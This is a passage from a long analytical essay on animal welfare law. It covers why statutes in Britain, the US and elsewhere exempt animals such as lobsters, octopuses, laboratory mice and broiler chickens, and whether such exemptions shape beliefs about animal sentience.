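The Act places no duty on anyone who catches, keeps, sells or cooks a lobster, and it creates no offence. The committee chooses which policies to examine and does not have to examine any. The government must reply to a report but can reject everything in it. The committee's recommendations must respect customs relating to religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The committee cannot report on policies in areas devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

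The Act makes the definition easy to widen. Ministers can add any invertebrate by regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve. The section sets no scientific test, but it does not let ministers remove animals. The power to extend in the 2006 Act is stricter, probably because that Act creates criminal offences. The minister must be satisfied from scientific evidence that the animals are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering".

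### The unused power, and live boiling

Birch and colleagues asked the government to use the 2006 power too, arguing that both groups had passed its scientific test. By April 2026 no minister had done so. In an opinion last updated that month, the Animal Sentience Committee called the differences between British definitions scientifically unjustifiable and recommended the 2022 definition for the laws on cruelty, farming, experiments and veterinary surgery. But Meredith and Hawkins (2026) wrote it as an opinion rather than a formal report under the Act, so the government does not have to respond.

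A-LAW asks whether extending the 2006 Act to invertebrates would make any practical difference to those that people eat. It would make little difference at sea, because the Act does not apply to anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. It could matter more on land, where a restaurant or wholesaler would have to meet the needs of a live lobster in its tank, and a court could decide whether boiling it alive caused unnecessary suffering.

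Lobsters already have some legal protection in England. A 2006 transport order forbids moving any cold-blooded invertebrate in a way that causes injury or unnecessary suffering. The 2015 regulations on killing also require people to spare invertebrates avoidable pain, distress or suffering. Nobody has officially said which ways of killing a lobster meet that test, so lobsters are in much the same position as farmed trout.

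The 2021 review recommends banning live boiling wherever a more humane method is available, unless effective electrical stunning comes first. Stunning reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water but does not abolish it. On current evidence, according to the review, the most reasonable methods are splitting a lobster's whole body, double-spiking a crab, or electrocuting either with a specialist device. The review identifies no existing method of killing cephalopods on fishing boats that can be recommended as humane.

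The government's Animal Welfare Strategy for England gave boiling live crustaceans as an example of avoidable suffering, and the government has since repeated that it intends to end the practice. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, a report for the catering trade, stresses that this was neither a new announcement nor a change in the law. The Animal Sentience Committee's response to the strategy, *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025*, says the government still needs to address how the law protects decapods and cephalopods more widely.

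From 1986 until 2000, Britain banned declawing, in which fishermen remove a crab's claws and return the animal to the sea. An EU regulation then overrode the ban. Birch and colleagues are highly confident that declawing causes suffering and want the ban restored.

### Lobsters in other countries

The cruelty law in New South Wales counts a crustacean as an "animal" only while it is in a place, such as a restaurant, where people prepare food or offer it for retail sale. The law therefore protects a lobster in a restaurant, but not on a fishing boat or in the home of a customer who bought it at the dock. This rule combines a species limit with an exemption based on use, and it leaves out the fishing industry entirely.

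New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 covers fish, octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and crayfish. It excludes other invertebrates, such as cuttlefish and shrimps, unless the government adds them by order. Anyone who kills captured crabs or rock lobsters commercially must first make them insensible.

Norway's 2009 Act covers fish, decapods, squid, octopuses and honey bees, and it requires people to take the animals' welfare into account when fishing. Norway is the clearest case of a country with a large fishing industry that gave broad protection to the animals it catches.

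Swiss animal welfare law covers vertebrates and lets the government decide which invertebrates to add. The government has added cephalopods and decapods. Since 2018, cooks have had to stun lobsters before boiling them, and suppliers may no longer transport live lobsters on ice. The UK's 2022 Act imposes no specific duties like these, though they cost landlocked Switzerland less than they would cost a country with a lobster fishery.

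### America's laboratory octopuses

Cephalopods have no protection under the US Animal Welfare Act or the PHS Policy. NIH expects the institutions it funds to apply the government's general principles of humane care to all their animals. But the institutions don't have to report on cephalopods, and scientists applying for grants don't have to justify using them, as they would for mice.

In 2020 the New England Anti-Vivisection Society, Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic and other organisations and experts petitioned NIH to include cephalopods in the PHS Policy's definition of "animal". NIH's weaker proposal, in September 2023, was to leave the definition unchanged but issue guidance that institutions should have a committee or similar body approve cephalopod experiments in advance and inspect the facilities twice a year. The Transmitter reported that NIH requires no such approval for work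 on any other invertebrate, including the fruit flies and roundworms that laboratories use in huge numbers.

Research institutions objected to NIH's proposed guidance on cephalopods. COGR, an association of research universities, cited the state of knowledge about the animals' bodies and behaviour and asked NIH to replace the guidance with "suggested approaches". The University of California's *UC Comments on NIH/OLAW's RFI on Proposed Guidance* questioned whether the agency had the authority to extend its principles to cephalopods. This legal objection has some force, since the principles' title refers to vertebrates. NIH could answer it by changing the definition, as the petitioners wanted, although the university doubted that NIH had the power to do that either.

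Congress then encouraged NIH to make the change, in language accompanying the 2026 appropriations act. In a letter of 1 September, Senators Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse asked the agency when it would act (Senator Booker's office, 2026). They complained that the 2023 proposal omitted requirements to monitor animal use after approval, justify it in grant applications and report failures. Their point about monitoring is somewhat overstated. Under the proposed text, which the American Physiological Society (APS) reproduced in its comments, oversight was expected to continue after approval, though institutions had some choice of method.

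NIH postponed the guidance on 20 November after receiving 75 comments. According to DefendAnimals.net's *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* (2026), the agency cited gaps in knowledge about the needs of each species, their pain and how to kill them humanely. It will wait for better evidence on standards and for the next edition of the *Guide*, the manual that American laboratories follow. Until then, it encourages committees to review cephalopod studies but leaves the decision to them.

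These gaps are real, and a committee can't do much to require pain relief for a squid if it doesn't know which drug works. But NIH's web page links to published guidelines on cephalopod care from European laboratory-animal scientists and from AAALAC, so committees would have some guidance. The burden would also be small, since in August 2026 NIH counted 13 funded projects that used live cephalopods, 11 of them active.

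American states have moved faster on farming. Washington banned octopus farming in 2024, and California then banned both octopus farming and the sale of farmed octopus, according to Food Ingredients First's *Coalition urges Japan to rethink octopus farming research support*. Legislators have introduced similar bills in several other states, in Congress, and in Chile and Mexico. The Spanish company Nueva Pescanova had planned the world's first commercial octopus farm in the Canary Islands but has repeatedly delayed it. Birch and colleagues considered high-welfare octopus farming impossible because octopuses are solitary and often attack one another in confined spaces.

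### Farmed insects

Insects remain outside nearly all of these laws. The EU's farm animal directive excludes invertebrates, and its slaughter regulation covers only vertebrates. Yet EU feed law treats insects as farmed animals when restricting what producers may feed them.

British definitions of "animal" also vary with the purpose of each law. The Zoo Licensing Act 1981 covers insects, and the rules on veterinary medicines cover bees, but the 2006 and 2022 Acts cover no insects. In England, the duty to avoid causing invertebrates unnecessary pain when killing them presumably applies to farmed crickets, though a prosecution seems unlikely. The Animal Sentience Committee notes growing discussion of sentience in some insects and arachnids. It wants a regular process for reviewing the evidence and updating the law, but has not yet recommended adding insects.

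### Who had to change what they did?

The British and EU extensions each followed an official assessment of the science, and none of the assessors claimed certainty. But the evidence alone does not explain which proposed extensions were adopted. In 2005 the EU's advisers recommended protecting both cephalopods and decapods in laboratories, but the EU protected only cephalopods. In 2021 Birch and colleagues recommended covering decapods under both the new Sentience Act and the existing cruelty law, but decapods were added only to the Sentience Act, which imposes no duties on the people who handle them.

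Most of the successful extensions required few people to change what they did. Few British scientists worked on the common octopus in 1993, and Washington banned octopus farms before any commercial ones existed. The Sentience Act put its duties on ministers, and New South Wales protected lobsters only once they reached a kitchen or shop. The main exception is Norway, which has broad protection despite its large fishing industry.

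The NIH case shows that a low cost isn't enough either. The agency had only 13 projects to oversee, but it decided that knowledge about care should come before guidance. Britain protected the common octopus in 1993 without being certain that it could suffer. The minister could do this by order because the 1986 Act included a power to extend its protection to more animals. Such a power doesn't require ministers to act, though. Parliament included a similar one in the 2006 Act, and twenty years later no minister had used it to protect an invertebrate.

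## Are there good reasons for exempting whole categories of animals?

A legislator who leaves mice out of a welfare law may believe that mice feel no pain, that their pain matters less than a dog's, or that protecting them would cost too much. The wording of the exemption rarely shows which reason lay behind it. The US Animal Welfare Act, for example, excludes mice bred for research without giving a reason.

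The right reply to an argument for an exemption depends on the reason given. Evidence can overturn the belief that an animal feels nothing, as it did for octopuses in British laboratories. The belief that an animal's pain matters less is a moral claim, which evidence can't refute. But it justifies less than people tend to assume, since someone who counts a mouse's pain at a tenth of a dog's still has a reason to require a cheap painkiller. An objection about cost should weaken if someone finds a cheaper way to protect the animal.

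The British government cited a lack of evidence when it left invertebrates out of the 2006 Act, while USDA and Senator Helms cited cost when they defended the exclusion of mice. Legislators seldom say that some animals' pain matters less than others', but some laws are hard to explain otherwise. Utah, for example, reserves felony charges for cruelty to companion animals, and a lighter penalty for torturing a pig saves law-abiding farmers little money.

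### Scarce inspectors and better-fitting rules

APHIS already has too few inspectors for the facilities it covers, so making them responsible for mice as well could take effective protection away from dogs and monkeys. An unenforced law can also do harm by reassuring the public that someone is checking on the animals.

This is a good reason to set priorities, but a weak reason to exempt animals. An agency can send most of its inspectors to the worst facilities while the same legal duties apply everywhere. The federal judge who ruled against USDA in 1992 said something similar about rats. A legal duty can also help animals that no inspector visits, because a laboratory's own veterinarian can cite it to a reluctant manager. And if the aim is to help as many animals as possible with each visit, the present exemptions are an odd choice, since one broiler house can hold more than 20,000 birds,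 far more animals than any kennel.

Defenders of exemptions also argue that other rules may suit an animal better. Standards written for dogs would be nearly useless for trout, which need clean, oxygenated water more than exercise. This argument supports separate standards, like those APHIS wrote for birds. It can also support an exemption when another law protects the animal equally well, as the PHS Policy arguably does for mice at universities. But Congress also exempted companies with no federal grants, when it could have limited the exemption to laboratories that follow that policy.

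### Human benefits

Someone can accept that mice suffer and still think that a cancer treatment is worth their suffering. Cheap chicken also matters to families with little money. On this view, exempting animals means deciding in advance that human interests outweigh their pain.

However, the US Act already leaves researchers free to put human interests first, even when they use animals it covers. Cohen notes that when Congress first required laboratories to use painkillers, in 1970, the committee assured scientists in its report that the researcher "still holds the key to the laboratory door". The 1985 amendments were stricter, but they still allowed exceptions to the standards when a research protocol specified them, and they did not require anyone to show that an experiment was important enough to justify the pain. Covering mice on the same terms would therefore have stopped very little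 research.

Human benefits can justify only the harms that help to produce them. A study of untreated pain has to leave pain untreated, but it doesn't need filthy cages, and a category exemption covers both. In 1999 the campaign group PETA sent a North Carolina prosecutor videotapes that it said showed workers at a hog farm beating pigs with metal tools. According to Reppy, the state's exemption for livestock production was broad enough for the defence to invoke. Two of the workers instead pleaded guilty or no contest to lesser charges.

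The argument from cost is stronger for farming than for research, because giving each chicken more space raises the price of every chicken. But unless every possible improvement costs more than it is worth, the argument justifies only a modest standard that takes prices into account, not the absence of any standard.

### Clear lines

Farmers want exemptions partly because they need to know in advance what is legal. Reppy opposes broad exemptions but accepts a version of this argument. Juries could disagree about whether to convict a veterinarian for declawing a cat or docking a dog's tail, so he considers it rational for a legislature to declare in advance that such a practice is justified.

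But a law that settles those cases has to name declawing and tail docking, and it can do that without exempting everything veterinarians do. Exemptions that broad are often less clear than they look. North Carolina's exemptions cover only "lawful" activities, which Reppy takes to mean activities that break no law other than the cruelty statute. On that reading, a hog farmer could lose his exemption from the cruelty law because his waste lagoon violated state rules or he had not paid overtime.

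California exempts people who destroy animals "known as dangerous to life, limb, or property". In *People v. Thomason* (2000), people who had filmed a woman crushing mice and rats under her shoe claimed this exemption, arguing that rodents carry disease. The court had to decide whether mice bred as food for other animals were dangerous, and it held that only wild mice were.

An exemption can also be clear but arbitrary. Florida's cruelty law once exempted poultry shipped on steamboats and other craft. The state's supreme court struck the law down in 1953, reasoning that it would make a breeder a criminal if his roosters fought in his back yard but not if they fought on a boat.

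The people who benefit from exemptions may not mainly want clarity. A 2003 bill in North Carolina would have limited the exemptions from private cruelty suits to "commonly accepted practices". Lobbyists for the state's veterinarians and bioscience companies objected, and the committee dropped the phrase. The lobbyists may have feared lawsuits about what counts as common, but Reppy takes their objection as confirmation that the existing exemptions protect much more than accepted practice.

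### Half a law

An animal welfare bill may pass only if it exempts farms. In *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, Garner describes democracy as a counting exercise whose results will often disappoint animal advocates. Congress would probably not have passed the 1966 Act if it had covered chickens, and dogs and monkeys would have been worse off without it.

Laws that exempt some animals are sometimes extended to cover them later. When Congress banned most animal fighting across state lines in 1976, it left out bird fights in states where they were legal. Cohen found no reason for this exception in the committee reports. Congress narrowed it in 2002, so that even in those states it was against federal law to sponsor a fight knowing that someone had brought a bird across state lines for it.

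The U.S. Supreme Court has also upheld some laws that deal with one part of a problem and leave the rest for later. But Reppy knows of no case in which it used this reasoning to save an exemption from a criminal statute. North Carolina's courts have been stricter, rejecting a Sunday closing rule that applied to billiard halls but not to bowling alleys.

But nothing obliges a legislature to widen the law later. Poultry raised for food has been outside the US Act since the 1970 amendment extended it to other warm-blooded animals, and the 2002 amendment made it harder to add laboratory mice. Industries also defend the exemptions they have, as the research lobby did when USDA promised to cover rodents. Legislators who expect to widen a law later could make its exemptions expire after ten years unless they vote to renew them. The industry would then have to find the votes to keep its exemption,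 instead of animal advocates having to find the votes to end it.

### Five exempt animals

If exemptions followed the evidence about sentience, the exempt animals would be those for which the evidence of pain is weakest. The table below compares five animals under US law. The entries for octopuses and crabs use the grades from the 2021 review by Birch and colleagues. The review did not score the other three animals, so their entries are rougher.

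| Animal | Evidence that it feels pain | Treatment under US law | Rough number used | Who would pay for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mouse | Very strong; scientists use mice to study pain | Outside the US Animal Welfare Act; the PHS Policy applies if a federal health agency funds the work | Probably over 25 million a year in the US, including rats | Laboratories, and through them taxpayers and buyers of medicines |
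| Broiler chicken | Strong; birds have a brain structure with connections like those of the neocortex | No federal protection in practice; most state cruelty laws exempt customary farming | Most of the nearly 9 billion poultry slaughtered each year in the US | Farms, meat companies and shoppers |
| Farmed salmon | Fairly strong, mainly from behaviour; a few scientists still doubt it | No federal welfare standards; some state cruelty laws leave out fish | Probably hundreds of millions a year worldwide, few of them in the US | Fish farms and shoppers |
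| Octopus in a US laboratory | Very strong (7 of 8 criteria) | Outside both the US Animal Welfare Act and the PHS Policy | Unknown; NIH counted 13 funded projects using live cephalopods | A few laboratories and their funders |
| Crab in a kitchen | Strong for true crabs (5 of 8 criteria) | No federal welfare standards; some state cruelty laws leave out crustaceans | Unknown; fisheries usually record catches by weight | Restaurants, fishing businesses and diners |

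All five animals are exempt even though the evidence that each is sentient is at least fairly strong, so doubts about sentience can't explain the American exemptions well. Cost is a better explanation for the mouse, the chicken and the salmon, because people use them in enormous numbers and organised industries would have to pay for their protection. It is a poor explanation for the octopus, which a few laboratories could protect for very little money.

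These five cases can't show what causes an exemption, because they include no animals that the law protects. Adding some doesn't settle the question. Laboratories hold far more mice than animals covered by the US Act, which fits the idea that Congress exempts animals that are too numerous to protect cheaply. But it fits equally well with the idea that Congress protects animals people keep as pets. Comparisons within a species are more informative, since nobody thinks that a calf on its way to slaughter feels less than the calves the Act covers in medical research.

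England's main welfare statutes cover all five animals except the crab. The evidence about mice is the same in both countries, so something else must explain why they treat mice differently.

Even generous lawmakers can write exemptions that don't match the evidence. New Zealand protects squid but not cuttlefish, although Birch and colleagues scored the evidence for both the same. Britain's Sentience Act covers farmed shrimps despite doubts about their sentience, and a legislature that does this would find it hard to justify leaving out better-studied animals.

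### One rabbit under two laws

The Australian political scientist Siobhan O'Sullivan argued that exemptions based on how animals are used are unfair even by the standards of people who think some species matter more than others. She developed the argument in her doctoral thesis, *Animal Visibility and Equality in Liberal Democratic States* (2007), and in her book *Animals, Equality and Democracy* (2011). The Wheeler Centre's notice for her talk of the same title gives an example. If a family buys a rabbit as a pet and later sells it to a fur farm, the law protects the same rabbit very differently after the sale.

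Most writers on animal ethics compare the treatment of animals with that of humans, and O'Sullivan calls the difference the "external inconsistency". She is more interested in the "internal inconsistency", the unequal treatment among animals. Ranking humans above rabbits, or dogs above rabbits, can't explain why a rabbit loses protection, because its species hasn't changed. She then appeals to a principle that liberal democracies already claim to follow, that the state should treat like cases alike unless it can point to a relevant difference.

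This makes the argument useful in politics. In an essay in *The Political Turn in Animal Ethics*, O'Sullivan and Smith recommended that campaigners for legal reform concentrate on internal consistency, because this approach does not challenge the widespread belief that humans are superior. Johannsen (2019), reviewing the collection, thinks that even people who reject that belief could use the argument as a strategy. Schmitz, another contributor, is less willing to compromise, and argues that a society has to decide whether animals belong to its moral and political community before it can know which disagreements about them deserve respect.

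O'Sullivan attributes the inconsistency to visibility. She argues that legislators protect the animals voters see, and the public sees pets and zoo animals but rarely the inside of a broiler shed. According to NHBS's page for the book, laws for hens in petting zoos are more comprehensive than those for chickens raised for meat. She also objects to this on democratic grounds, because citizens can't help set standards for practices they never see. She proposes a common minimum standard for captive animals. For example, farmers could keep three laying hens in a cage only if the public would accept seeing hens caged that way in a pet shop.

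The evidence that visibility explains which animals the law protects is suggestive but narrow. Kroezen, in a review of O'Sullivan's *Animals, Equality and Democracy*, points out that it comes mainly from four Sydney newspapers and the law of New South Wales. That state's rule on lobsters fits the theory well, since it protects them in restaurants and shops but not on fishing boats. Laboratory dogs fit less easily, because the public sees them no more often than laboratory mice, yet the US Act protects only the dogs. O'Sullivan could answer that people know dogs from home, and she does write that the community "needs to know and like an animal" before the law will protect it effectively. But that would explain the dogs' protection by how much people like dogs, not by how visible the laboratory animals are.

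The most serious objection to O'Sullivan's argument is that how an animal is used may itself be a relevant difference. A fur farmer could say that his rabbit suffers as a pet rabbit would, but that its suffering produces something people want. O'Sullivan's argument can't rule this out, but under it the farmer would have to say what the benefit is and why it justifies the harm. A blanket exemption for fur farms would let him avoid the question. Consistency also doesn't determine how much protection animals should get, since a government could treat both rabbits alike by repealing the law that protects pets.

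### Singer, Francione and a defender of unequal protection

The philosopher Peter Singer argues for a more demanding standard, that similar suffering should count equally whatever the animal's species. This would rule out valuing a mouse's pain at a tenth of a dog's, which O'Sullivan's argument would allow as long as the law applied the same discount to pet mice. But as Milligan (2015) explains in *The Political Turn in Animal Rights*, equal consideration leads to equal treatment only where the interests at stake are equally weighty. Singer could therefore accept an exemption for an animal that feels nothing. He could also accept one on grounds of cost if protection would do more harm than good, but only after counting the animal's suffering in full.

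Gary Francione, an American law professor, doubts that ending exemptions would achieve much. He argues that the law treats animals as property, so welfare laws protect them only as far as their owners' use allows. The law forbids pain that serves no purpose but permits pain that makes the use possible or profitable. Milligan describes him as opposing any reform that modifies exploitation without ending it.

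Much of American law supports Francione's description. Many laboratory hamsters go without pain relief although the US Act covers them, and prosecutors seldom charge farmers for customary practices even in states with no farming exemption. But welfare laws have sometimes restricted profitable uses. Britain banned veal crates while they were still common, and California stopped the sale of pork from closely confined sows despite the industry's objections. Francione may be right that such laws leave the ownership of animals intact, but sows are better off when they have room to turn around.

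*Escaping Species Hierarchy*, a reply to the legal scholar Raffael Fasel on the IACL-AIDC Blog, a constitutional law site, defends unequal protection. It argues that humans are one another's equals simply because they belong to the same species, and that equality is not the right principle for non-human life, so different species might have different rights. One attraction of this view is that a person's equal status doesn't depend on intelligence or any other ability. Singer would reply that species is no better a reason for ignoring pain than race is.

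Even if the view is correct, it can't justify most exemptions in American law. Fasel and his critic both attach rights to species, not individuals, so all mice should have the same rights. But the US Act treats wild and laboratory-bred mice differently.

A defender of these exemptions might instead argue that people owe more to some animals because of their relationship with them. The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka take a view of this kind in *Zoopolis* (2011). As Milligan summarises it, they would treat domesticated animals as members of the political community and wild animals as members of their own sovereign communities. An owner would then have duties to a dog that nobody has to a deer. But people also breed chickens and laboratory mice and make them dependent, so on this view these animals have a stronger claim to care than a mouse from a barn, even though the US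 Act gives the barn mouse more protection.

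## Do exemptions lead people to deny that the exempted animals feel?

The wording of an exemption rarely gives the reason for it, so people may guess at one. Someone who learns that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out laboratory mice might guess that mice don't feel much, although the senator behind the exclusion argued mainly about money and paperwork. If many people guess this way, exemptions could help sustain the belief that the exempted animals feel little, even where nobody used that belief to justify the exemption.

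The idea that exemptions lead people to deny that the exempted animals feel combines three claims. The first is that labels such as "food" change how people see an animal's mind. The second is that people take a statute as a sign of what society thinks of an animal and adjust their own views to match. The third is that institutions stop asking questions about animals they have no duty to protect. Psychologists have tested the first claim in several experiments, but these vary whether people eat an animal, not whether the law protects it. Much of the evidence for the other two comes from research on other subjects, such as same-sex marriage and gun violence.

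### Calling an animal food

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about Bennett's tree kangaroo, describing it as unique to Papua New Guinea. They chose an animal that distant strangers ate so that no participant would feel guilty about eating it.

Each participant read one of four descriptions of tree kangaroos. One gave only facts about their numbers and breeding. Another added that storms often knock them out of trees and kill them. In the other two, local people ate the meat, either from animals they hunted or from animals that storms had killed. Both also mentioned cooking methods that keep the meat tender. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

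People who had read about the meat thought the tree kangaroo less able to suffer. Death alone made no detectable difference, since people who read only about the storms gave much the same ratings as those who read the plainest description. It also didn't matter whether local people hunted the animals or found them dead. The standardised effect of the food label was −0.40, or a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations between people who read about food and people who didn't. That is a large effect, but about 20 people read each description, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The paper also reports an overall test statistic and a p-value that can't both be correct.

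The label had a weaker effect on moral concern (−0.19), which could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Bratanova and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that calling the animal food makes people see it as less able to suffer, and that this lowers their moral concern for it. But participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, so caring less about the animal could also have led them to see it as less able to suffer.

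The study's preferred explanation is attention. Participants also completed five sentences about the tree kangaroo, and those who had read about its meat mentioned food 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 times for the rest. Someone who is thinking about tenderness and flavour may not be thinking about pain. A legal phrase such as "bred for use in research" might work in a similar way by drawing attention to what a mouse is for. But telling people only that the Act doesn't cover mice doesn't suggest a use for them, so the result doesn't apply directly to legal status.

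Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011) argue in *Don't Mind Meat?* that people who like both meat and animals have a motive to think the animals they eat have simpler minds, because this can reduce the uncomfortable conflict they feel. In their first study, 63 meat-eating Australian students rated the mental capacities of 32 animals, including gorillas, prawns and houseflies. They tended to give lower ratings to the animals they were more willing to eat (r = −0.42).

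This correlation can't show which belief came first, so the researchers ran two experiments. In one, 66 meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep on grass. They read that one animal would move to another paddock and graze, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. The students rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on a 7-point scale, and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08.

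In the other experiment, 120 students wrote an essay about where beef or lamb comes from, with roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards and half expected to taste an apple. Average ratings of the animals' minds fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among the students who expected meat, but only from 4.40 to 4.38 among those who expected an apple. Both groups had thought about how farm animals become meat, so the difference probably came from expecting to eat it. *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) had reported a similar result with dried beef and nuts. Eating the beef lowered the moral status people gave to a cow, though it affected their view of the cow's mind only indirectly.

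### How well do the food experiments hold up?

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies by Bastian and colleagues with 959 American meat-eaters, after registering their methods in advance. The correlation between edibility and mind was almost the same as in the original (r = −0.45). The animal bound for slaughter again scored lower for mind, at 4.66 compared with 4.81.

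They report this second effect as d = 0.30, down from 0.40 in the original. This figure divides the average difference between the two animals by how much that difference varied from person to person. Divided by the spread of the ratings themselves, the difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations. The effect is therefore reliable but small, and people who had just read that a lamb would be butchered still credited it with nearly as much of a mind as the other animal.

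In both versions of the experiment, participants always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so they might have given lower ratings to any animal they rated later. The study with the roast meat makes this less likely, because the students who expected an apple also rated two animals and their ratings barely fell. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study.

The correlation depends on which animals are on the list. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that Possidónio and colleagues found no link between how edible an animal seemed and how much mind people attributed to it. That study used ratings of the 120 pictures in the *Animal Images Database*, which contained far more mammals and birds. The correlation is also weaker across participants than across animals. Participants who credited animals in general with richer minds were hardly less willing to eat them (r = −0.06).

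Eating habits don't fully explain how people rank animals. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found that vegetarians and vegans credited most kinds of animal with greater mental capacities than meat-eaters did, but both groups rated some kinds lower than others.

None of these experiments varied an animal's legal status. The law treated the cow and the sheep the same way whichever one the students imagined going to the abattoir. Farm exemptions apply to animals that people already think of as food, so thinking of a pig as food could lower people's estimate of its mind just as much in a state with no farm exemption as in a state with a broad one.

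### What people learn from a law

The federal judge who ruled against USDA in 1992 thought that excluding rats and mice signalled government approval of cruel conditions. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) examines statutes in Idaho and Utah that prevent animals from being recognized as legal persons. He argues more broadly that making animals nonpersons "justifies, enables, and normalizes acts of violence against them". He supports this with legal theory and a close reading of the legislative debates, but did not measure what people in either state believe.

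Researchers have better measurements for a much more famous legal change, the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied reactions to it in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). Their first study recruited more than 1,600 people before the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the court was very likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others that it was very unlikely to. The researchers had invented the expert panel behind these predictions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. People who expected a favourable ruling thought that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more,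 and also supported it more themselves.

In their second study, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the real decision. After the ruling, people thought public support had grown, but their own opinions stayed the same. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that the jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years, and appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

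The common summary of this research, that the ruling changed perceived norms but not attitudes, therefore fits the real decision but not the experiment. Tankard suggests that other beliefs, such as religious ones, keep personal opinions from changing. The experiment may also have measured a reaction that would have faded in a few days.

Some studies over longer periods do find changes in attitudes. *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities* links laws recognising same-sex relationships to a 3.6-percentage-point rise in the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The rise appeared only after a law passed, which suggests that the law caused it. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell faster once American states had legalised same-sex marriage, but grew in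 states that did so only because the Supreme Court forced them to. Turnbull-Dugarte's *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (2020) reports a backlash in Israel after news of the American ruling.

All of these laws extended protection, whereas an exemption withholds it. Roy, Hehman and Axt (2023) studied a closer parallel to exemptions in *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes*. Using data from 211,133 Americans, they found more negative attitudes towards transgender people in states with more discriminatory policies. But voters who already held those attitudes may have elected the legislators who adopted the policies.

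It's hard to apply any of this to mice, because a signal can't change people's minds unless it reaches them. The Supreme Court's ruling was national news, but the Senate approved the exclusion of laboratory mice by voice vote, and few people outside laboratories and animal welfare groups probably noticed. Customary-practice exemptions for farming are probably just as obscure. Laboratory staff are more likely to know what the Act covers, so if the exclusion sends a signal, it probably reaches them first.

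Beliefs about pain may also respond to law differently from opinions about marriage. People might treat a law as evidence that experts have looked into whether an animal feels, which would make the law more persuasive. Or they might regard the question as one for scientists and ignore the law. An experiment could test this by varying an animal's described legal status while keeping the description of its use the same, but nobody seems to have published one.

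### Do institutions stop asking?

Because laboratory mice are excluded, USDA doesn't count them, so American officials know less about them. The exclusion also gave officials a reason not to pay for the study on covering them that Congress ordered in 2002.

That study would have covered numbers and costs, not whether mice feel pain. Scientists kept studying pain in mice because they use mice to understand pain in people. The exclusion may even have encouraged this work by sparing some laboratories inspections and paperwork. An exemption can therefore stop officials from counting animals while scientists continue to study what those animals feel.

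The EU's 2010 directive covered cephalopods but not decapods, which allows a rough test of whether legal protection encourages research on sentience. If it does, the evidence on cephalopods should exceed the evidence on decapods, but Birch and colleagues found no dramatic difference in 2021. This counts against a large effect, though not conclusively, because their review included studies from before the directive and from outside the EU, which could hide a recent increase in European work on octopuses.

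Legal coverage might do more to improve practical knowledge of anaesthesia and care. A scientist with a legal duty to limit a squid's pain needs to know which drugs work. NIH's decision to wait for better evidence before issuing guidance could therefore become circular, because American laboratories have little reason to do the research until the agency acts. Counting papers on cephalopod anaesthesia from before and after 2013, when British law began to cover all cephalopods, would show whether the duty made a difference. The count would need to include papers on decapods and papers from American laboratories, because interest in octopuses may have grown everywhere for other reasons.

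### The comparison with gun research

In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Tony Rost points out in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, that the amendment did not ban research on gun violence. He says funding for that research nevertheless fell by 96 per cent, and the shortage lasted 24 years. Rost uses the example to criticise state laws that declare AI systems non-conscious, though he accepts that those laws work differently because they don't restrict research funding.

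The same difference weakens the comparison with animal exemptions. The Dickey Amendment applied to one agency's spending, and the agency's officials depended on Congress for next year's budget, so they had good reason to avoid any study that a hostile member might call advocacy. The definition of "animal" in the US Animal Welfare Act doesn't limit what anyone can spend on research, so NIH can fund studies of pain in mice without legal risk.

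The spending clause that blocked USDA's rule in 2000 is a closer parallel, but it restricted rulemaking, not scientific work. The decision not to pay for the 2002 study is more like what happened to gun research, since no law required the agencies to drop the study and Congress had asked for it. The comparison with gun research therefore fits how governments collect information about excluded animals much better than research on whether the animals feel.

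### Researchers who wanted rodents covered

Surveys in the 1990s found that most animal researchers wanted the law to cover rats and mice, which USDA had excluded since 1971. This suggests that exclusion doesn't lead people to dismiss an animal's feelings, because scientists who had worked under it for years would be likely to show that effect.

The best-known of these is Plous and Herzog's survey of oversight committee members, published in *Science* in 2000. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Poll Shows Researchers Favor Lab Animal Protection*, 494 of the 565 members they approached responded (87 per cent), so there is little risk that only people with strong views replied. They asked members which animals the Act should protect "regardless of the species now covered".

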